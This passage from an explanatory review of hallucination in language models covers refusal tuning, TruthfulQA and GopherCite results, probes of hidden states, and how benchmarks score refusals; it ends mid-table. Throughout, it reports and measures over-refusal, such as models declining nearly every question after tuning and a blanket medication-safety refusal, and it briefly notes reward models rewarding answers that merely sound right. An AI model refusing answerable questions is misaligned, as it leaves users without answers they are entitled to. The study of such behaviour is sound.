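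| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CASAL | Dataset | Short factual questions, either clearly known or clearly unknown | Few guesses and little over-refusal |
| Shi and colleagues | Subject, from mathematics to general questions | Questions without a possible answer | Three of four models refused at least 70%; over-refusal not measured |
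| *ConfQA* | Dataset | Short factual questions and the confidence sentence | Very few wrong answers, many right ones lost |
| *ConfQA* | Dataset and wording | Short factual questions | A modest fall in wrong answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Wording | Unanswerable questions | No refusals |

Changing the prompt's wording weakened the learned refusal more than changing the subject did. This would be surprising if refusal tuning taught a model to examine its own knowledge, because removing an instruction doesn't change what the model knows. The result fits better with the model learning which response suits which kind of prompt. If refusal is tied to an instruction to decline when unsure, it can carry over to new subjects while that instruction is in the prompt and disappear when it is removed.

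The format of the questions also matters. ConfQA also trained models on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions and tested them on short open questions. It did this with R-Tuning, which keeps the correct answer and adds an expression of doubt, and with its own method, which replaces the answer.

| Training | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 35.9% | 44.1% |
| R-Tuning on MMLU | 20.3% | 41.7% | 38.0% |
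| R-Tuning on DBpedia | 3.7% | 13.0% | 83.3% |
| None, with the confidence sentence | 16.8% | 35.2% | 48.0% |
| ConfQA on MMLU, with the sentence | 0.6% | 0.5% | 98.8% |
| ConfQA on DBpedia, with the sentence | 4.9% | 2.1% | 93.1% |

Training on MMLU with R-Tuning made the model guess more often on SimpleQA, while training on MMLU with the ConfQA method made it decline nearly every question. The R-Tuning model had learned some caution, since its wrong answers on the DBpedia questions fell from 26% to 8%. The ConfQA model also declined 93% of CRAG questions, although the untrained model could answer more than half of them, so SimpleQA's difficulty does not fully explain its refusals.

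The choice of labels also matters. Training the model on the correct answer to every DBpedia question, including those it had got wrong, raised its wrong answers on SimpleQA from 35% to 68%. Guessing carried over to a new dataset as readily as declining did. A method that kept an answer only if the model was right in at least four out of five attempts led it to decline 99% of SimpleQA questions.

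A model can easily apply a policy of always answering or always declining to any question. Deciding when to decline requires an estimate of what the model knows, and that estimate carried over less reliably. ConfQA's 70% precision on SimpleQA shows that the estimate can partly carry over to a new dataset. TruthRL's 34% on MuSiQue shows that it can be far off when questions need more steps, even for a model that does well on simpler ones.

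## Adversarial tests: questions written to draw false answers

Most questions in the transfer tests were hard because the model lacked the facts. A model that has the facts can still answer an adversarial question wrongly, because the question's wording or the model's training text favours a particular false answer. Refusal tuning may not help much here, because a model can be confident of a popular falsehood.

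### Common misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 short questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used the experience to write 380 more, without testing them on the model.

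Theoretical limits on hallucination mostly assume error-free training text, but web text repeats some errors more often than it corrects them. Suppose that in 70% of the passages about broken mirrors, breaking one brings seven years of bad luck. A model minimises its pretraining loss by giving that answer a probability of 70%. If it then always picks the most probable answer, it repeats the superstition every time. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood. GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 14,812 as the answer to 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A model that fits its training text more closely should make fewer arithmetical errors but more imitative ones, so larger models could do worse.

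Lin and colleagues count an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so they score "I have no comment" as true but not informative.

| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truth | 58% | 63% | 21% |
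| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging falsehood | 13% | 98% | 11% |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, and 87% were both true and informative.

Part of the small models' lead came from uninformative answers. For example, the smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question with "You smash a mirror." The largest model gave a slightly higher share of answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. But uninformative answers can't fully explain the lead, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version where such answers weren't available.

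Selecting questions to be hard for the largest GPT-3 also lowered its score. Its average truth score was 0.28 on the 380 questions that had not been tested on it beforehand, compared with 0.21 on the full set, but the smallest version still did better on those 380, with 0.38. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the style of the questions was not the main obstacle.

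### What a TruthfulQA score means now

The tendency of larger models to do worse on the multiple-choice questions soon reversed. Anthropic tuned a model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers always preceded the question. Its larger versions did worse without this tuning, as GPT-3's had, but with it scores rose again at the largest sizes. InstructGPT showed a similar rise. Gopher, a DeepMind model with more carefully filtered pretraining data, did too, so tuning was not the only way to produce the rise.

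Scores from recent models are harder to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been online since 2021, so the pretraining data of any later model may include them. A high score could mean that a model has learned to avoid repeating misconceptions, or only that it has learned the right answers to these 817 questions, though a low score is still informative.

Some reference answers are also doubtful. An outside checker disagreed with them on 7 of 100 questions, although Lin and colleagues suspect the checker was mistaken on some of these. According to one reference answer, most items are legal to carry in the United States, except "items that can be used as weapons". This is wrong by the test's own standard of literal truth, since a walking stick can be used as a weapon and almost anyone may carry one. Small differences between very high scores therefore mean little.

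The automatic grader is another source of error. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model to judge answers, and its agreement with human raters was usually about 90% or higher. Agreement fell to 80% on longer answers, which GPT-3 wrote under a different prompt. One of these answers correctly named the Atlantic salmon as the largest animal in Loch Ness, but the grader marked it false because it began with a joke that the largest is the monster. Chat models often write long, qualified answers, so this grader may underrate them.

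### A quotation can support a false claim

Letting a model search the web seems an obvious way to correct misconceptions, since many pages debunk them. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter version of Gopher trained to accompany each answer with a verbatim quotation from a page found through Google.

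Menick and colleagues first prompted Gopher with a few examples to write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Contractors rated these, and about 5,000 good ones became the first SFT data. SFT lasted only 60 steps, enough to teach the format without changing the model much. The software could also force each quotation to match its source exactly. Contractors then compared pairs of answers, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained on about 33,000 pairs to predict their preferences. The team used it both for RL and to choose the best of many sampled answers. Both the contractors and the reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page.

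The contractors judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true). The table shows the share of answers that passed both tests. The first set has short factual questions from Natural Questions. The second comes from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations posted on Reddit.

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
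|---|---|---|
| SFT, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| RL, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | 80% | 58% |
| RL, best of several answers | 75% | 67% |

Reference answers with passages, both human-produced, passed 83.5% of the time on Natural Questions. The test sets had only 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5, so the margins of error are about 6 to 8 points. When the system declined the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, over 90% of the remaining answers passed on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5.

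On TruthfulQA, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. At least 36.9% of its answers were therefore false despite apparently good evidence. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

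Both pages are accurate, one about an advertisement and the other about a work of fiction, but GopherCite answered as if they described the real world. This is a different problem from a search engine returning a misleading passage. Menick and colleagues had told their raters that support meant being convinced that a claim was true, but the training data contained no cases like these.

Requiring a model to support its answer with a quotation can push it towards a false answer. GopherCite correctly said that people use all of their brain, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use only a tenth. But people rarely write that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model can more easily find the advertising slogan to quote than a passage supporting the true answer. Claims such as "No US president was ever an AI researcher" are also hard to support with a quotation, because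 no single short passage is likely to establish them.

Gopher, with an ordinary question-answering prompt and no search, gave true answers 31.0% of the time. GopherCite did worse on this measure, but it also avoided the question less often. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite, so search, tuning and quotation together made almost no difference to that share. Declining the questions with low reward scores might not help much, because the reward model learned to give high scores to well-supported answers, and many of these falsehoods looked well supported.

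### Questions with a false premise

The question about firemen rests on the false premise that they do something special to such houses. A writer can construct such a question by taking a false claim and asking for a detail that would exist only if the claim were true. TruthfulQA also asks "Why shouldn't you sit close to the television?", and the largest GPT-3 replied that it can damage your eyes. If the question had been whether sitting close damages your eyes, "no" would have been a natural reply. The "why" version asks for a reason, so a correct response has to reject the question.

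*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* found that tuning usually didn't make models more likely to agree with a false belief stated in the prompt. But a stated belief is easier to dispute than one the question assumes, and a model that has learned to correct stated beliefs may still overlook assumed ones.

Asking about invented names is a simpler way to measure the second case. A request to describe something assumes that it exists, so if the name is made up, any description is wrong.

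### Things that do not exist

Bang and colleagues made such names by mixing and swapping words from real ones, then checking a database to confirm that the result didn't exist. They produced 2,000 in each of four subject areas. For another set, language models invented the names and a web search confirmed that nobody used them. The requests came in ten wordings, such as "I'm curious about" followed by the name. A judge model, which agreed with human judges 95% of the time, decided whether each response treated the thing as real. The false acceptance rate is the share of responses that did.

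In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) ran a version of this test with 2,000 invented species and medicines. They mainly compared ordinary language models with diffusion models (LLaDA and Dream), which fill in the words of a response in parallel over many steps. But they tested both base and instruction-tuned versions, so their results also allow a comparison before and after tuning. The last two columns show how often the same models declined questions about real facts from Wikipedia.

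| Model | Invented names accepted: base | Tuned | Real questions declined: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 96% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 80% | 18% | 19% |
| LLaDA 8B | 87% | 87% | 21% | 12% |
| Dream 7B | 99% | 48% | 27% | 11% |

Tuning had no consistent effect. The tuned Llama model accepted more invented names and declined fewer real questions, so it seems to have become more likely to answer any question. The result for Qwen is more encouraging, because the tuned model accepted fewer invented names without declining many more real questions. LLaDA's two acceptance rates are both 87.10%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

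Dream's large improvement is mostly spurious, because its tuned version often replied that it couldn't provide information on medications, a safety response it might equally give about a real drug. Guo and Tan therefore regard its success as a false positive. The base models' results also need caution because a model that only continues text may go off topic, and a judge might not count that as accepting the name.

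A similar question arises with two other tuned models, LLaDA2.0-mini and Ling-mini-2.0. LLaDA2.0-mini is a diffusion model built from Ling, an ordinary language model, and the two were tuned differently. LLaDA2.0-mini accepted 39% of the invented names, while Ling accepted 80%. When asked about "forage axacap", Ling began to describe a medicine "also known as Foraxacabep". LLaDA2.0-mini answered a question about "zenfotil lozenges" by saying that no widely recognised medication had that name. Nearly half of its 1,215 refusals began "As of now, there is no...".

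A stock phrase doesn't prove that the model refuses indiscriminately. LLaDA2.0-mini declined only 6% of the real Wikipedia questions, about as many as Ling did, but those questions weren't about obscure medicines. A fairer control would mix real but little-known drugs with the invented ones to test whether the model also denies that the real ones exist.

### Knowing the facts and failing to use them

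In both kinds of trap, the model may lack the fact it needs. The July 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, in which models chose between two similar scientists, tried to separate this from a failure to use facts the model has. The researchers removed the names from 9,090 scientists' profiles and kept the most similar pairs, so that the candidates would be hard to tell apart. Gemini then wrote the descriptions, including the fact that rules out one candidate.

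One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a foreign member of the Royal Society and never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Edward Witten, because Albert Einstein fits every detail except the last. In separate conversations, Hu and colleagues asked whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. A model that answers both of these questions correctly but chooses Einstein for the description has apparently failed to use facts it can recall.

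| Model and setting | Errors on all questions | Both separate answers right | Errors when both right | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76% | 19.0% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86% | 2.6% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 60% | 34.5% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 79% | 6.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 86% | 7.9% | 35% |
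| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87% | 6.3% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97% | 2.0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 98% | 2.6% | 27% |

Missing knowledge contributes to the errors, since every model erred more often when it got at least one separate answer wrong. But in six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model got both separate answers right.

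These figures somewhat overstate what the models knew, because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other will get both right about half the time and only one right the other half. The number of questions with just one right answer is therefore a rough ceiling on the number where a lucky guess made both answers right. Claude with low thinking had 667 questions with just one right answer. If lucky guesses produced as many questions with both answers right, and the error rate was the same, they would account for about 266 of the 424 errors Claude made when both answers were right. For Gemini with low thinking, they would account for only 16 of 57. Lucky guesses may explain many of Claude's apparent failures to use its knowledge, but they don't explain all of them in either model.

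Supplying both scientists' profiles nearly eliminated the errors. The models made none in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could compare the candidates once they were given the facts, which favours fact-conditioned generation when the supplied facts are correct and relevant.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to a tendency to favour common associations. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit their data, because in all eight settings the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. If the tendency exists, it must come from more specific links, such as those between a scientist and a prize or university. The researchers couldn't check how common those links were because they had no access to the commercial models' training data.

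Their second test needs no specialised knowledge. In the example that inspired it, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 4% for Gemini to 36% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The prompts contained the deciding condition, so the errors are hard to attribute to a missing fact.

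The study by Hu and colleagues doesn't settle whether instruction tuning helps, because every model they tested had already been tuned and they included no base versions. In their review of earlier work, they call the effect of RL from human feedback on hallucination "debated". They cite InstructGPT's improvements in truthfulness, but reward models measure truth imperfectly, so training against them can encourage answers that merely sound right.

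### False belief or going along with the question

A model might give a false answer because it has learned the falsehood and would repeat it however the question was worded. It might also answer a direct question correctly but give a false answer when the question is misleading. TruthfulQA alone can't reliably separate these cases, because it mostly tests a misconception with only one form of question.

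The prompt encouraging truth raised GPT-3's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. GPT-3 seems mostly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones. If it had known the right answers and merely gone along with the questions, more right answers would probably have appeared. The prompt encouraging falsehood cut the share of true and informative answers to 11%, so on some questions GPT-3 could give the right answer but didn't under that prompt.

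A better test includes two questions about the same fact, asked in separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second. For the question about the year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize, the control would be "How many Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win?" A model that answers "two" but then gives a year for the third is accepting the false premise. If it answers "three", it has the fact wrong. "Did Marie Curie win three Nobel Prizes?" would be a worse control because it also encourages agreement.

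Hu and colleagues' separate questions follow this design, though lucky guesses remain a problem. Guo and Tan's test doesn't, because it asks only for descriptions. No model can have learned a false belief about zenfotil lozenges, but a model might treat any name that sounds like a medicine as real. Asking directly whether the lozenges exist would show whether the model can recognise the name as unfamiliar when the request doesn't assume they are real.

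The two kinds of failure need different training. A model that has learned a falsehood needs the correct fact or a reason to decline. One that goes along with misleading questions needs practice in rejecting them. Ordinary instruction data may not provide that practice, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT's data did not. More thinking can also help with the second kind of failure. It cut Claude's error rate from 19.0% to 2.6% on questions for which both separate answers were right, without new facts or further training.

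## Studies of model internals: which errors tuning can reach

A model can learn to decline the questions it would get wrong only if something inside the network distinguishes them from the ones it would get right. Researchers find a clear difference when the model has almost nothing stored about the subject of a question, but a much weaker one when the model draws on a strong but misleading association.

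### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A network processes text in layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, the token's hidden state. A probe, like the one that Newman and colleagues used to filter claims, is a small classifier of these hidden states, often in the form

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from examples labelled right or wrong. The network itself doesn't change. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

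The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Like average precision, AUROC measures only ranking. For example, if a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

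### Errors with and without an association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's hidden states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether its output is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago". That link helps a model say where he taught law, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago. (The paper's own example of a correct use of the link, that he studied there, is false.) A model that has stored nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston might also name a birthplace, such as Portland, but without drawing on any link to her name. The researchers call the Obama error an associated hallucination and the Johnston error an unassociated one.

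They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's name, so that later tokens could not draw on it. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

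$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the output distributions before and after blocking. A value of zero means that the name made no difference. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and otherwise as unassociated.

| Answers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
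|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

Inside Llama, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The researchers compared the hidden states at layer 25 for the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The average cosine similarity was about 0.2 within the correct answers and within the associated errors. The unassociated errors were more alike, at about 0.5, because little information about the person had reached the last token, leaving mostly the wording that the prompts shared. The silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for cleanly separated groups, was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers but only 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers.

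The researchers then trained a separate detector for each kind of error. These are the AUROC scores for Llama:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

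For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 and 0.92. With a cutoff of 0.9, Llama's last-token probe caught 84% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 23% of correct answers.

Some of this contrast comes from the way the errors were sorted. The associated group contains the errors that depend on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so they had to resemble correct answers in that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results. They also found the resemblance when they corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, and this evidence depends less on the sorting.

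### What refusal tuning did to each kind of error

The more direct test tuned Llama to refuse. The researchers took 1,000 errors of one kind, replaced the answers with refusals, and added 1,000 correct answers unchanged. They trained for one pass and tested on 200 new examples of each kind.

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new unassociated errors, 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse an associated error than a correct answer. Training directly on associated errors raised refusals of new ones only to 33%.

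Popularity matters because a model can form a strong association with a person's name only if its training text mentioned that person. Cheang and colleagues grouped people by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were correct.

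If the refusal rates from the tuning experiment also hold within the most popular group, the results for 100 questions would be roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 52 | 37 |
| Wrong, associated | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong, unassociated | 34 | 6 |
| Declined | 0 | 47 |

Tuning would still remove two thirds of the errors, but it would also remove 15 right answers. Associated errors would make up 62% of the remaining errors, up from 29% before tuning. For people so famous that the model always has some association to draw on, few errors would be unassociated, so tuning would do little better than withholding answers at random. This predicted failure on popular subjects fits the adversarial tests, where models repeated widespread misconceptions and confused similar scientists. The prediction also fits CASAL's good transfer between sets of short questions,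 since that method relies on known and unknown questions having different activations.

The prediction goes well beyond the data, though. Both models are small, and each prompt was a sentence to be completed with one of four kinds of personal fact. The averages also hide variation, since many correct answers must fall below the threshold that separates the two kinds of error. An error just under that threshold counts as unassociated even though it may depend heavily on the subject's name, so another threshold would change the counts and perhaps the refusal rates. An AUROC of 0.69 is also above chance, so longer training or a better method might make some use of the signal.

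### Detectors on new datasets

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies errors in its training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) found this in RAGTruth, a set of responses to supplied texts. Annotators marked content that the texts didn't support, so the dataset mostly covers faithfulness errors. The responses answer questions, summarise news or describe a business from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries contained an error.

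Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It scored 0.71, while published detectors that use the model's internals scored between 0.70 and 0.75. When the researchers trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the overall scores were between 0.48 and 0.55, about what guessing would get. They know of no general detector that works, but they do not claim that one is impossible.

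One reason may be that models represent correctness differently from task to task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, report that linear classifiers trained on different tasks have little in common and don't transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds that, in five models, the directions separating right from wrong answers on three benchmarks never had a cosine similarity above 0.31. But a direction learned from school science questions still raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points in three of the models.

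Other results on RAGTruth seem to contradict each other. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on it, and all scored between 0.43 and 0.57. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports 0.88 to 0.89 for a simple probe. The probe reads the hidden states of a separate model that is given the source text, the question and the finished response. It also scored at least 0.77 within each task, so recognising the type of task can't explain its success.

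The amount of training data probably explains part of the gap. Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 labelled responses, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 and held back a fifth of them for testing. On a different benchmark, HaluBench, two of their supervised probes reached about 0.91. Hidden states therefore contain usable information about errors, at least for a probe trained on many similar examples. Refusal tuning also learns from labelled examples, so it runs the same risk of relying on accidental cues.

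### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Models also learn to refuse harmful requests, and these refusals overlap with refusals from ignorance. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model should refuse because it can't know the answer, and one for the number of a real private person, which it should refuse for safety. Each is paired with a similar request that the model should answer.

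For each type of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for the refused prompts and those for their counterparts:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i^{\text{refuse}}) - h(x_i^{\text{answer}})\big].$$

They did this for three instruction-tuned models and for versions they had tuned further on both types of refusal. In the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. Adding either direction to a model's hidden states generally made it refuse more of the prompts it should answer, although the effect was small in some models.

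The overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals is uneven. Probes trained to recognise safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly (guessing would get 50%). The grounds for refusing became distinct mainly in the last layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two types of refusal separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

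Safety training could therefore lower a measured hallucination rate by making a model more likely to refuse in general. That may be why the tuned Dream model so often declined to describe invented medicines. The order of training also matters. When Son and colleagues taught safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, the models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct factual answers. The reverse order largely avoided both problems.

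These results are better evidence of how a model refuses than of whether it refuses the right questions. The researchers kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so the data contains no confident errors. Most of the knowledge prompts also concern things that are fictional or don't exist, so they are more like a question about Brenda Johnston's birthplace than one about Obama's.

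### Answers that a model holds but does not give

Refusal is not the only remedy for an associated error. If the right answer is somewhere in the weights, training might get the model to give it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For a question $q$, they measure knowledge as the share of pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$ that a scoring method $S$ puts in the right order:

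$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs. Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. Another is a probe that reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe orders the answers better than any of the output-based methods does.

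One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The paper's example includes two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answers' probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, while the probe did so in all eight. This looks like an associated error, yet the hidden states contained enough information to pick out the right answer.

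On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the right answer never appeared among the 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first once the researchers added it to the list.

Such knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but a real system can't add answers it doesn't have, so the model would have to learn to produce them.

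This doesn't contradict the poor detection of associated errors, because the probe in *Inside-Out* compares candidate answers to the same question, while a refusal detector has to compare answers to different questions and decide which are too risky to give. In the Volvo example, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct but scored only 0.465, so a rule that rejects anything below 0.5 would have rejected it. Similarly, a model might hold enough information to rank Honolulu above Chicago when given both, but show no warning sign when it is about to say "Chicago".

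Larger models seem to store many facts they can't readily recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34%.

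The definitions widen this gap, since a model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. But the strict definition of knowing can't explain why rare facts are so much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. It could directly recall 63% of the rare facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular ones. Some errors about obscure subjects may therefore be failures of recall too, even though refusal tuning would treat them as ignorance.

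When models built to think before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues suggest that tuning could also improve recall, although they didn't tune any models. The interference account of forgetting supports this idea, because in that account a rival answer can overtake the right one without erasing it.

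None of these studies checked whether the errors that resist refusal tuning are also the ones with a hidden right answer. One could sort a model's errors by blocking attention to the subject, then test whether a probe ranks the right answer first for the associated errors. Where it does, rewarding right answers or training the model to think first might correct errors that resist refusal tuning. Otherwise, the missing fact would probably have to come from outside the model.

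## Released models: what measurements show

For most widely used models, outsiders can compare only the finished products, not the same model before and after tuning. These comparisons help people choose a model, but they are weak evidence about training, and which model comes out ahead often depends on how the test scores refusals.

### How the main tests treat a refusal

SimpleQA reports right, wrong and declined answers separately. For SimpleQA Verified (2025), a smaller version with 1,000 questions, Google removed near-duplicates and corrected doubtful reference answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card (technical and safety report) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It reports that the model reached 70.2% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, compared with about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the remaining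 30% of questions Mythos Preview declined and how many it got wrong.

Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, gives one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for declining. As with TruthRL's rewards, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, because the company removed those that had become too easy.

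FACTS Grounding, a Google test from 2024, supplies a document and asks for a longer response, such as a summary. Judge models reject any response that doesn't adequately address the request, so a refusal fails. They then check whether the document supports every claim in the remaining responses. A response fails if it includes a true claim from memory that the document doesn't support, as in the benchmark by He and colleagues. But a model can still raise its score by making fewer claims, as Qwen3-4B may have done after Wang and colleagues trained it.

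| Measure | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The same as a wrong answer |
| SimpleQA's F-score | Lowers the score about half as much as a wrong answer |
| AA-Omniscience net score | No points gained or lost |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Lowers the rate |
| FACTS Grounding | The response fails |

### High accuracy with many wrong answers

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

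Artificial Analysis calculates that rate as a share of the responses that weren't correct, so it has to be converted to find how many of all the questions a model got wrong. For Fable, the net score is enough. If 68% of its answers were right and the difference between right and wrong was 46 points, 22% were wrong. Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so

$$c - i = 54, \qquad i = 0.11\,(100 - c),$$

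where $c$ and $i$ are the percentages of right and wrong answers. This gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table below counts partly right answers as declined, and its figures are rounded.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
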